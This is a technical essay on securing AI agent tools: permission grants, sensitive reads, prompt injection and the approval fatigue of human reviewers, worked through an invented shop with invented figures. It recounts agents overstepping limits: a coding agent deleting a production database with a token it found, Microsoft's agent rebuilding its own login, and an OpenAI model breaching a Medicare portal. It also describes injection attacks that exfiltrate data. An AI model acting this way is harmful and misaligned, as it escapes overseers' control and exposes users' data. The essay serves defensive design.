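Suppose a seasonal worker's account can only read tickets and add notes. A supervisor asks the agent to give the worker access to the returns queue, and the agent assigns a role called `operations_admin`, which can also change payout accounts and delete customer records. Three weeks later, someone steals the worker's password, redirects two sellers' payments and deletes five customer records. At the invented losses of $15,000 per payout change and $4,000 per deletion, the shop loses $50,000.

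The gates on the agent's payout and deletion tools wouldn't help, because the thief uses the administration website instead of the agent. One bad permission grant can therefore undo much of the shop's other protection.

Removing the role afterwards is quick, but it may not end the thief's access. The thief could have used the role to create a key or a second account, and those may keep working. OpenAI similarly notes that ending an agent's task may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Whoever responds therefore has to end the task and revoke the credentials.

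### Actions that count as permission changes

Some tools that change permissions don't have "role" or "permission" in their names, so the inventory needs a broad definition.

| Change | Example at the shop | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Role or group | Adding a worker to the finance group | Every power the group has, including any it gains later |
| New key or token | Creating a payment key for a test | A key that works for anyone who copies it |
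| Sharing setting | Opening a folder of seller contracts to anyone with the link | A link that people can pass on |
| Consent to an outside application | Letting a scheduling app read the support mailbox | An app that can read new mail until someone withdraws consent |
| Password reset | Sending a reset link to a new email address | An account under the control of whoever owns that address |
| Removal of a safeguard | Switching off the second step of a login | An account that a stolen password is enough to open |
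| The agent's own settings | Adding a tool, or ending approval for large refunds | Weaker rules for every later task |

Password resets are easy to mistake for routine customer service. Meta's AI support tool for helping locked-out Instagram users recover their accounts sent reset links to addresses that didn't belong to the account, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Attackers exploited this from about 17 April 2026 until Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta said at most 20,225 accounts were affected, since some requests may have come from the real owners.

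Meta traced the failure to a bug in separate code, which never compared the address with the one on file, so a better model might not have prevented it. A check in the reset system itself would have prevented it, because the check needs only the account's record and the address in the call.

An organisation can also get permission tools by installing a server for its other tools. In Stein's study, the most popular of the high-stakes servers used worldwide manages permissions in a digital workspace and also sends emails. A team that installs it to send emails gets the permission tools too, unless someone switches them off.

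### How AWS labels them

MCP's annotations have no label for permission changes, but AWS has one in its identity service, which controls who may do what in a customer's account. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts actions into five levels. In AWS's examples below, a "bucket" is a container for stored files.

| Access level | What the action can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Show that something exists, but not its contents | `ListBucket` |
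| Read | Show contents and attributes | `GetObject` |
| Tagging | Change only the tags attached to something | `TagRole` |
| Write | Create, change or delete something | `DeleteBucket` |
| Permissions management | Change who has access | `PutBucketPolicy` |

AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy (a document listing what an account may do) that includes the last level.

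Since June 2025, AWS (2025) has published these labels in machine-readable files. Each action has four true-or-false properties, for listing, tagging, writing and managing permissions, and a plain read has all four set to false. A script can look up every action that the agent's credential allows and put the permission changes at the top of the inventory. It should test for permission changes before writes, because AWS lets one action have both properties. Otherwise, it would group attaching a new policy to an account with uploading a file.

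The labels also miss some grants. AWS's table of identity actions lists `AddUserToGroup`, `CreateAccessKey` and `CreateLoginProfile` (which gives a user a password) only as writes, yet adding an account to an administrators' group makes its holder an administrator. The table also classifies changes to password rules inconsistently, since deleting the rules counts as permissions management but updating them counts as a write. The shop should therefore go through the identity service's write actions by hand.

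Two other gaps are less obvious. AWS's definition leaves out network controls, so opening a database to the internet wouldn't get the label. Permissions can also depend on tags. If a policy lets staff delete anything tagged "test", an agent with only tagging rights could make a live database deletable by changing its tag.

Detaching a policy needs the same care as attaching one, because policies can forbid actions as well as allow them. For example, detaching a policy that forbids deletion makes deletion possible.

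### A token with too much authority

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

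Crane had stored that token for adding and removing web domains. It also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting live data, and Crane says nothing warned him of this when he created it. One call deleted the database and the backups kept in the same volume.

The Greek news article *Αδιανόητο* (Ta Nea, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a customer's rogue AI that had a token with full permissions and called an old deletion route that lacked the usual delay. Rental companies spent a weekend without their booking records before Cooper restored the data from emergency backups. Railway now requires confirmation before every deletion.

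Crane and Cooper disagree about who was at fault, but both describe a token that allowed far more than its job required. If it had worked only for domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided. That limit would also have blocked every other call outside the token's purpose, which requiring confirmation before deletions would not.

A person, not an agent, made the grant in this case, at a time when the token seemed harmless. This is a reason to apply the same checks to grants by staff.

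### Checks on a grant

The agent shouldn't have a standing right to grant permissions. It can write a request naming the account, the role, the reason and an end time, and a separate service with its own credential can make the change once someone approves it. AWS has separate actions for creating and accepting a request for temporary access, so a customer can let an agent create requests but allow only a person to accept them. A policy can also limit how long the requested access lasts.

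The service must check the request against the rights of the person who made it. Suppose a junior employee asks the agent to add him to the finance group. He couldn't do this himself, but an agent using a service account that can change any group could do it for him. Microsoft forbids this for its Azure SRE Agent, which manages cloud systems for teams that share it. The agent's environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it.

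A ceiling on an account's permissions limits the damage from a mistaken grant. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes one version, in which an account can do only what both its policies and its boundary allow. In its example, a user's policy allows her to create other users, but her attempt fails because her boundary doesn't include that action. She can't take the actions her boundary does include either, because a boundary grants no permissions by itself.

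For the seasonal worker, the calculation would look like this:

| Action | In the wrongly granted role | Within the ceiling for support staff | Can the worker do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue small refunds | No | Yes | No |
| Change payout accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Delete customers | Yes | No | No |

The agent still chose the wrong role, but the worker ends up with roughly the access the supervisor wanted. This limit works only if the agent can't raise it, which is why AWS counts removing a permissions boundary as permissions management. *Granularity levels in AWS IAM policies*, a developer's guide from advancedweb.hu, calls the ability to change one's own permissions effectively equivalent to administrator access, and the inventory should record it that way.

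Grants should also expire. If the shop reviews everyone's access every three months, a wrong grant will last about 45 days on average before the next review. A grant that expires after eight hours lasts less than 1% as long. With that limit, the role would have expired before the thief stole the worker's password three weeks later. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones.

The system that grants a permission has to revoke it, since an agent may crash or fail to do so. Someone also has to check what the account's holder created in the meantime, because a new key can keep working after the role ends. Whoever checks must be able to see the keys. Until November 2026, only the creator of a shared token at Railway could see or revoke it, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). Administrators can now review all shared tokens.

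Setting permissions to expire has limits. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough to allow it. Permanent employees also need the same access every morning, so the shop could set their permissions to end after 90 days and have a manager renew them.

As with payments, the last check is approval by someone other than the requester. The supervisor who asked for access to the returns queue expects a request about returns and may approve whatever appears. A second person has less reason to assume the request is right, but needs to see more than the role's name. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and the resource it touches. For a grant, the most useful detail is what the account will gain. Few people would remember everything that `operations_admin` includes, but "new: change payout accounts, delete customers" is hard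 to miss on a request about returns.

### Settings the agent can't write to

All of these checks depend on settings, such as the list of tools, the refund limits and the rules for approval. If those settings are in a file that the agent can edit, it can use a general file-writing tool to change its own permissions. It may do this without malice, for example by treating an approval rule as an error to fix so that it can finish a task.

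Microsoft describes a similar case from an early test of its agent. When its short-lived GitHub token expired partway through a task, the agent read its own source code, worked out how the login process worked, and asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new tokens to its own files for reuse. The software around the agent was supposed to decide what access it received, but the agent decided for itself. Having a person involved didn't prevent this, since the researcher completed the login at the agent's request.

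Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine that doesn't share files with the software that sets policy, supplies tools and handles credentials. When a program in that machine needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. A proxy outside the machine swaps the placeholder for a real credential, valid for one call to one destination, so the agent has nothing to rebuild when a token expires.

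The shop can get part of this benefit with little effort by keeping its agent's settings in a separate repository, which the agent's credential can read but not change. Memory needs similar treatment if several people share an agent, because one user can teach it a habit that later affects a colleague with more authority. Microsoft still finds gaps in its own system. In one recent case, an action was blocked in one tool, but the agent could still run it another way. The company doesn't report how often this happens, so its account is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the new design works.

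### Whether such calls are too rare to come first

One could object that the shop should first gate a tool the agent uses all day, because the agent seldom changes permissions. In the shop's invented figures, there are only 20 role grants a month.

A strict gate costs little because there are so few role grants. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, checking every grant takes five hours a month. Based on the figures used to rank the tools, each review prevents about $200 of expected loss, enough to pay for more than three hours of review at $60 an hour.

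Waiting also causes problems, especially when an engineer needs access at night to repair the website. The shop can prepare an emergency role for this, with a low ceiling and a two-hour limit, and alert the head of IT security whenever someone uses it.

The objection is stronger for an agent that runs a large company's IT help desk. If it makes 5,000 grants a month, reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 1,250 hours a month. Software could approve any grant that matches the standard role for the employee's job in the staff database and send the rest to a person, since a wrong grant is most likely to do damage in those cases.

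The shop's customer support agent makes only 20 role grants a month, which is also a reason to ask whether it needs `grant_role` at all. At five minutes each, an administrator could make these grants by hand in under two hours a month.

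## Reading sensitive data and combining tools

The most serious problem with gating write tools first is that it leaves sensitive reads ungated. A disclosure can't be undone, unlike a role that the agent wrongly granted, which an administrator can revoke.

Approving outgoing messages doesn't solve this. The agent that summarises customer cases, for example, has already read the records by the time a message needs approval. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what data an agent can read and where it can send data.

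A bad read is also harder to notice than a bad write. If the agent overwrites a customer's address, the customer will complain when the parcel goes missing. Copying a record leaves it unchanged, so a shop that doesn't log reads may never find out. How much the shop can repair depends on the data. It can replace a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make a leaked medical history private again.

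### Three capabilities that together leak data

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. A prompt injection in that content can make the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing.

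Within a few weeks in mid-2025, researchers demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and GitLab's Duo chatbot. In the attack on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email, an outsider's email contained instructions that could make Copilot send out company data inside a web address. This attack, known as EchoLeak, involved no payment, deletion or other write that an approval rule would normally catch. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all vulnerabilities of this kind, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

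Those fixes don't protect an organisation that assembles its own set of tools. One tool can also provide more than one of the capabilities. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can put text into it by sending an email. GitHub's server provided all three, because it could read public bug reports and private code repositories, and publish proposed changes.

### Why `search_emails` has no fixed risk level

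A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog uses a tool called `search_emails` to show why a tool can't have a single risk rating: the same search can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. A session is one run of the agent, during which the model has access to everything it has read so far.

| What else the agent can do in the session | Worst result of a malicious email in the mailbox |
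|---|---|
| Show the user a plain-text summary | A misleading summary |
| Add events to the user's own calendar | False appointments |
| Email anyone, or open any web page | A stranger receives the user's private mail |

The first row specifies plain text because an email can leak data through an image, even when it goes only to the agent's own user. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without approval, and the message could include an image stored on an outside site. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image, and the request could carry a link for downloading the user's files without a login.

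The post also mentions an attack that researchers built from a malicious calendar event, a calendar MCP server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Someone reviewing the calendar server alone would have found little wrong, because the route out was through the code-running tool.

OpenAI therefore advises testing tools both individually and in combination. The shop's nine tools make 36 pairs, but a disclosure test only needs to cover combinations that could read sensitive data and send it out. `get_customer_record` is the only tool in the shop's inventory that reads sensitive data. That data can leave through `send_customer_email` or in the agent's reply to whoever is chatting with it, so there are two routes to test.

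### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent may have no more than two of these three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
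|---|---|---|
| Input | Content an attacker could control | The same |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing anything |
| If a session has all three | Remove one | Remove one, or supervise the agent |

The Rule of Two covers malicious deletions because its third property is wider than the trifecta's. If hidden instructions in a customer's message cause the agent to delete an account, the attack falls outside the trifecta because no data leaves the shop.

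Meta says an email assistant can be protected by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The shop's support agent can't use the first option because strangers write to it, and it can't answer much without customer records. That leaves restrictions on what it sends and changes. Having a person review all of its writes would cost about $33,000 a month at the invented prices, so the shop would have to rely mostly on "another reliable means of validation", such as refund limits in the payment system.

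An agent can also change from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then switch off outgoing communication before opening internal systems. The web pages stay in the model's context, so the agent may still follow an instruction hidden in one of them, but it can't send anything to the attacker while communication is off. Communication must therefore stay off for the rest of the session.

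In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected to a diagram that marked untrusted input plus the power to change things as safe. He is right that this pair can do harm. An agent that can't open customer records but can send email in the shop's name could still send thousands of people a false demand for payment. Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a bad action without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

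### The Medicare statistics portal

An agent can also read data it shouldn't without an attacker telling it to. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an experimental model on research questions as part of internal training and evaluation. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to use published statistics to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

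Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

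OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's security staff saw the message the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect it.

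The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the access and for the company's response. According to IT-Online's report of that statement, the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and had also written files. OpenAI still maintained that no individual's records were involved. Services Australia can replace exposed credentials, so the damage seems far easier to repair than a leak of patients' histories would have been. But the email and the statement differ on whether the model accessed credentials, even though OpenAI had the records of what its agent did.

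OpenAI attributes the breach to models taking unintended actions while looking up answers, which is a different cause from prompt injection. A gate on named write tools would probably not have prevented it, since looking up a statistic is an ordinary read. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, because the portal also held public figures that the agent was allowed to use. A safer design for this kind of task is to download the published tables in advance and give the agent only that copy. The copy will go out of date, though, and some questions will need a table that nobody downloaded.

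The same review found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria and retrieve aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this material should have been accessible. An inventory that lists only the credentials an organisation gave its agent will miss keys like this one.

### Narrowing the read

When an agent needs private data, the first fix is to have the tool return less of it. The shop can limit the fields and rows that `get_customer_record` returns, and the permissions its query runs with.

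Most customers want to know where their parcel is. A separate tool, `get_order_status`, could give them a delivery status and an expected date. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 monthly reads need nothing more, and the loss from those reads falls to almost nothing. The expected loss from customer records would then drop from $2,000 a month to about $500, without anyone reviewing calls. The company that runs the model would also receive fewer fields, which no later check on outgoing messages can achieve.

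Limiting which rows the agent can read reduces the worst case. If the software takes the customer number from the customer's login, the model never chooses whose record to open, and an attacker who takes control of a session can get only one customer's record. With the current credential, the attacker could have the agent open every customer's record.

An agent that serves employees should run each query with the access rights of the employee who asks. Suppose a warehouse worker asks a staff assistant what a colleague earns. If the assistant uses its own account, and that account can open the payroll, the worker sees the salary. A gate on outgoing calls wouldn't run, because the agent hasn't sent an email, fetched a web page or changed a record. If the query runs with the worker's rights instead, the payroll system rejects it.

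Some staff will still need the full record, for example to settle a disputed payment. The shop can keep the wide tool for them and require an open case number before it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, is stricter in its advice to individuals and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Someone planning a holiday can follow that advice, but the shop can't, because its agent needs customers' data to answer questions about their orders.

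### Tightening the session after a read

Data that the agent legitimately needs can still end up in the wrong place. The second remedy is to make outgoing calls harder once the session contains something sensitive or untrusted. Willison's newsletter drew a comment proposing this, which the Model Context Protocol post quotes. A simple version has four steps:

1. At the start of a session, the software sets two marks, "sensitive" and "untrusted", to off.
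2. Before the model sees a message or a tool result, the software turns on "sensitive" if it contains personal, confidential or secret data, and "untrusted" if an outsider could have written any of it.
3. Before any call that can send data out, the gate checks the marks. If either is on, the call may go only to an approved destination, and the gate holds anything else for a person.
4. The marks stay on until the session ends. A new session starts with an empty context.

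In the shop, when the agent has read a customer's record, the approved destination for an email is the address that was on file for that customer before the conversation began. The table shows how the rule applies to a request.

| Event | Sensitive | Untrusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer writes to ask about a parcel | Off | On | Anyone could have written the message, so the mark turns on |
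| `get_customer_record` returns the customer's record | On | On | The read runs, and the software notes the address on file |
| `send_customer_email` to the address on file | On | On | Allow |
| `send_customer_email` to an address given in the message | On | On | Hold for a person |

As with payout changes, the contact details have to predate the conversation, or an attacker could replace them first. If the agent opens a second customer's record in the same session, the gate should hold every later email, since software can't easily tell whose data it contains. The gate should also strip outside images from the message, as the Copilot Cowork attack showed.

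The rule would be impractical for a research agent, because the first web page it opens turns on "untrusted" and the gate would then hold each new page for approval. For such an agent, the gate could restrict web pages only when both marks are on. That still blocks the trifecta, but it no longer catches an agent that has read private data and then sends it to the wrong site by mistake.

The shop's cost depends on how many emails go to an address that isn't on file. If 5% of its 6,000 monthly emails do, a person would check 300 a month, or about ten a day, at a monthly cost of $600. In the invented figures, customer-record reads and emails together have an expected loss of $2,900 a month, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents about a fifth of that loss.

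The software also has to know which tools set which mark. Someone can write this down for nine tools in a few minutes, but not for hundreds of tools on other companies' servers. The existing MCP annotations have no label for sensitive data. GitHub and OpenAI together wrote the draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. Three smaller proposals in the March post would label tools whose output is unsafe, tools that handle secrets, and trusted tools.

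The working group on annotations is also considering labels on a tool's results. That would suit `search_emails` better, since one search may return a newsletter and the next a payslip.

### What tests and attacks have found

Willison considers the outgoing route by far the easiest of the three to cut without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. This makes it harder to send data to an attacker, but hidden instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the mode involves trade-offs in functionality and is not meant for everyone.

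A list of approved destinations can still let data leak if its entries are too broad. Anthropic's Claude Cowork let its agent contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files there, to an account the attacker controlled. Each entry therefore has to be a particular account or recipient rather than a whole site or the shop's whole mail server.

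The Claude chat assistant could leak a user's personal data just by reading web pages. It could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling the assistant to find its user's profile by following them. The sequence of pages it opened spelled out the user's name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the assistant's web-reading tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

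Model reviewers, AI models that judge a proposed call before it runs, have done well in recent tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, against 72 scenarios with hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at one scenario probably tend to give the same result, and with 72 independent trials the limit would be about 4%. Both calculations assume that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any reviewer could recognise a malicious software package in what looks like a normal instruction for running tests.

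He has long argued that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to set fixed limits on where the agent can send data, even when a reviewer performs well.

A person reviewing a held call may still approve a dangerous one. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. The session rule should therefore hold few calls, so that those it holds look unusual to the reviewer.

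None of these tests included the session rule, so they don't show how many attacks it would stop or how many ordinary tasks it would interrupt. A crude rule could interrupt many tasks, since a gate on all writes would have interrupted most of the successful runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. A rule that holds only messages to unapproved destinations should interrupt fewer. How many fewer depends on the agent's work, and the shop can estimate this by applying the rule to last month's logs.

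### Which reads can wait

People who would gate write tools first can fairly reply that most reads aren't sensitive. `search_help_articles`, which returns only public pages, accounts for 52% of the shop agent's calls. Gating it early would slow down every conversation without protecting any sensitive data.

They can also point out that a gate on the outgoing step often protects the data that was read. The session rule acts on `send_customer_email`, which is a write tool, and nearly all the successful attacks in Shavit's tests included a later write or outward call that a gate could have checked.

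That reply fails when no outgoing call follows. The warehouse worker sees the salary in the answer itself, the model's provider receives a record as soon as the agent reads it, and the agent on the Medicare portal had gone too far before it sent anything onward. It also fails when the outgoing step is a web page or a search that the organisation has classed as a read. Sensitive reads therefore need a limit of their own, and for the shop this changes the order:

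1. Narrow the sensitive reads by field, row and the requesting user's rights. Engineers can do this while people begin reviewing role changes, payout changes and deletions.
2. Apply the session rule to every route by which data can leave, including web pages and searches.
3. Add automatic limits to refunds, address changes and the remaining writes.
4. Leave public and low-sensitivity reads until last.

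When an agent can read private data but has no powerful write tools, the first tool to gate is the one that reads that data, because reading it is the most dangerous thing the agent can do. Examples are a mailbox summariser and an assistant that answers questions about staff records.

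## Choosing the check for each kind of action

Ranking the tools shows which to protect first, but each still needs a suitable kind of check. A person at the shop can review 20 role changes a month, but not 20,000 reads of customer records. There are five ways to respond to a risky tool, and many tools need more than one.

| Response | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
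| Withhold the tool | Every call to that tool | The same effect through another tool | None | Staff do the work instead |
| Apply a fixed rule | Calls that break the rule | Harmful calls that the rule permits | Almost none | Engineers' time to write and update it |
| Ask a model reviewer | Calls that don't fit the task, even if nobody wrote a rule for them | A share of harmful calls | Usually short | A model fee for each call, and harmless calls it stops |
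| Ask a person | Calls that look wrong to someone who knows the business | Whatever the request leaves out, or the person is too tired to notice | Minutes to hours | Staff time |
| Allow and log | Nothing before the call runs | Every harmful call, until someone reads the log | None | Storage, and time to read the log |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so engineers can test it before the agent goes live. But it covers only what its author thought of. A sample rule in *Permissions*, a manual page for Docker's agent, blocks commands matching `rm*-rf*`, which delete whole folders. It wouldn't block `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. Having a model write the rules doesn't solve this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose model-written rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

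A model reviewer can judge things that are hard to write as a rule. If the agent emails a customer a promise of free delivery for life, a rule that checks the address and the amount would allow it, because the address is correct and the amount is zero. A reviewer that knows the shop's policies could stop the message. However, a reviewer may give different answers on the same case. The developers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tested their reviewer by running the same cases repeatedly. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that when the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the reviewer's instructions were usually too vague.

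A person may know things that no system records, such as a seller having phoned this morning about a new bank. A person can also correct a tool call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms the proposed action, and in the other, a human operator can change its values or add information before it runs.

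When several responses apply to one tool, their order matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends checking the rules that deny calls first, then the rules that allow them, and sending any remaining calls to a person. Suppose the shop allows refunds below $100 and denies refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order. A $50 refund to a different card matches both rules, and it goes through if the software checks the "allow" rule first.

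### Defaults in three products

Some products set a default response for each class of tool, so customers have some protection before they write any rules. Others leave the choice to the developer.

| Product | Runs without asking | Asks a person | What happens to a denied tool or call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Reads | Writes and deletions | The agent never sees the tool |
| Docker's agent | Tools labelled read-only | Everything else | The agent receives an error |
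| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Tools the developer hasn't marked | Tools the developer has marked | The tool doesn't run |

GitLab is a platform for storing, testing and releasing software. The settings in the table come from GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which describes a feature still in beta. Hiding a denied tool keeps the model from wasting attempts on it. The feature also fails closed, so if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

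The same page is inconsistent about defaults: writes and deletions require approval according to its table, but any tool without a configured rule runs automatically according to a later passage. The rules also don't apply to agents in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically, although an earlier version of the page included such agents. GitLab's bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* adds that administrators' rules didn't affect approvals in sessions started from the command line. GitLab built a fix but left it off by default, according to *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*. An administrator should test for such gaps by having the agent attempt a harmless write from every place where it runs.

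Docker's agent checks each call's arguments as well as the tool's class, so a customer can allow `ls`, which lists files, and deny `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. It also has a mode for unattended work that runs safe calls and refuses all others, because nobody is there to approve them. The agent relies on labels such as MCP's read-only annotation, which a server can get wrong. Docker warns that the rules run in the client and aren't a security boundary.

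OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer toolkit, lets developers decide which tools need approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a pause before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. When the agent calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the software saves the state of the run and returns the pending call. The application can then collect a decision and resume, even much later. OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop, which is fine for showing the mechanism, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have calls logged and approved without review.

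None of these defaults would suit the shop unchanged. Under GitLab's, `get_customer_record` would run without a check, while 16,590 writes a month, including 8,000 internal notes, would wait for a person.

Defaults also fail if a tool is in the wrong class. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to classify each tool from its name, description and arguments. To test it, three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding a class of action, the rule missed 14% of the tools in that class and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. An organisation should therefore check the classes of its dangerous tools by hand.

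### How common approval before a call is

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins, as of April 2026.

| Mechanism | Products that use it | Papers on it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 of 21 | 4 |
| A person approves calls as they come up | 15 of 21 | 5 |
| Written rules | 14 of 21 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 of 21 | 8 |
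| Automatic checks of each call against the user's request | 0 of 21 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that human participation is indispensable for now, and treat the products' convergence on it as evidence. But the products may have converged on it partly because an approval button is much easier to build than a reliable reviewer.

The zero in the last row is also out of date. OpenAI released a model reviewer for its coding agent Codex in April, around the time the survey ended. Anthropic made one the default for most Claude Code plans in August, and Cursor did so for new users. These reviewers all consider what the user asked for, which is close to the feature the survey found in no product. The survey's account of the weaknesses of human approval has held up better, and those weaknesses are a large part of why the vendors adopted model reviewers.

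### Evidence of approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither gives the number of users or prompts behind its figure.

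A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of calls. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely. But people can also reject a plan because it is poorly engineered, so the two rates measure different things.

Planting dangerous commands is a better test because the right answer is known. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt their own files. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that did better than they did.

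People refused far more in two other studies. Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

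One likely reason for the gap is that the studies differed in how often requests were bad. Bad requests made up 39% of Yan's actions and half of Hossain's, but only one prompt in each of Anthropic's sessions was dangerous. The studies also differ in their tasks and participants, so we can't tell from them whether this explains the gap. Still, a real approval queue is more like Anthropic's sessions, and the shop shouldn't expect a supervisor to catch 60% of bad calls if nearly every call is fine. The 80% catch rate assumed when ranking the tools is plausible only for a short queue with good information, so it is worth testing with planted bad requests.

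Some users respond to the burden by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At the shop, the support staff who answer the prompts shouldn't be able to disable them.

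In Yan's study, users who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the agent's excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for users who set none. The 35 participants who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to review actions one by one, and they approved 67% of the excessive ones they saw, compared with 40% among people without rules. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. Still, the result is a reason not to ask each user to design the gate. The tool's owner is better placed to decide which calls never need a person's approval and which ones no user may approve.

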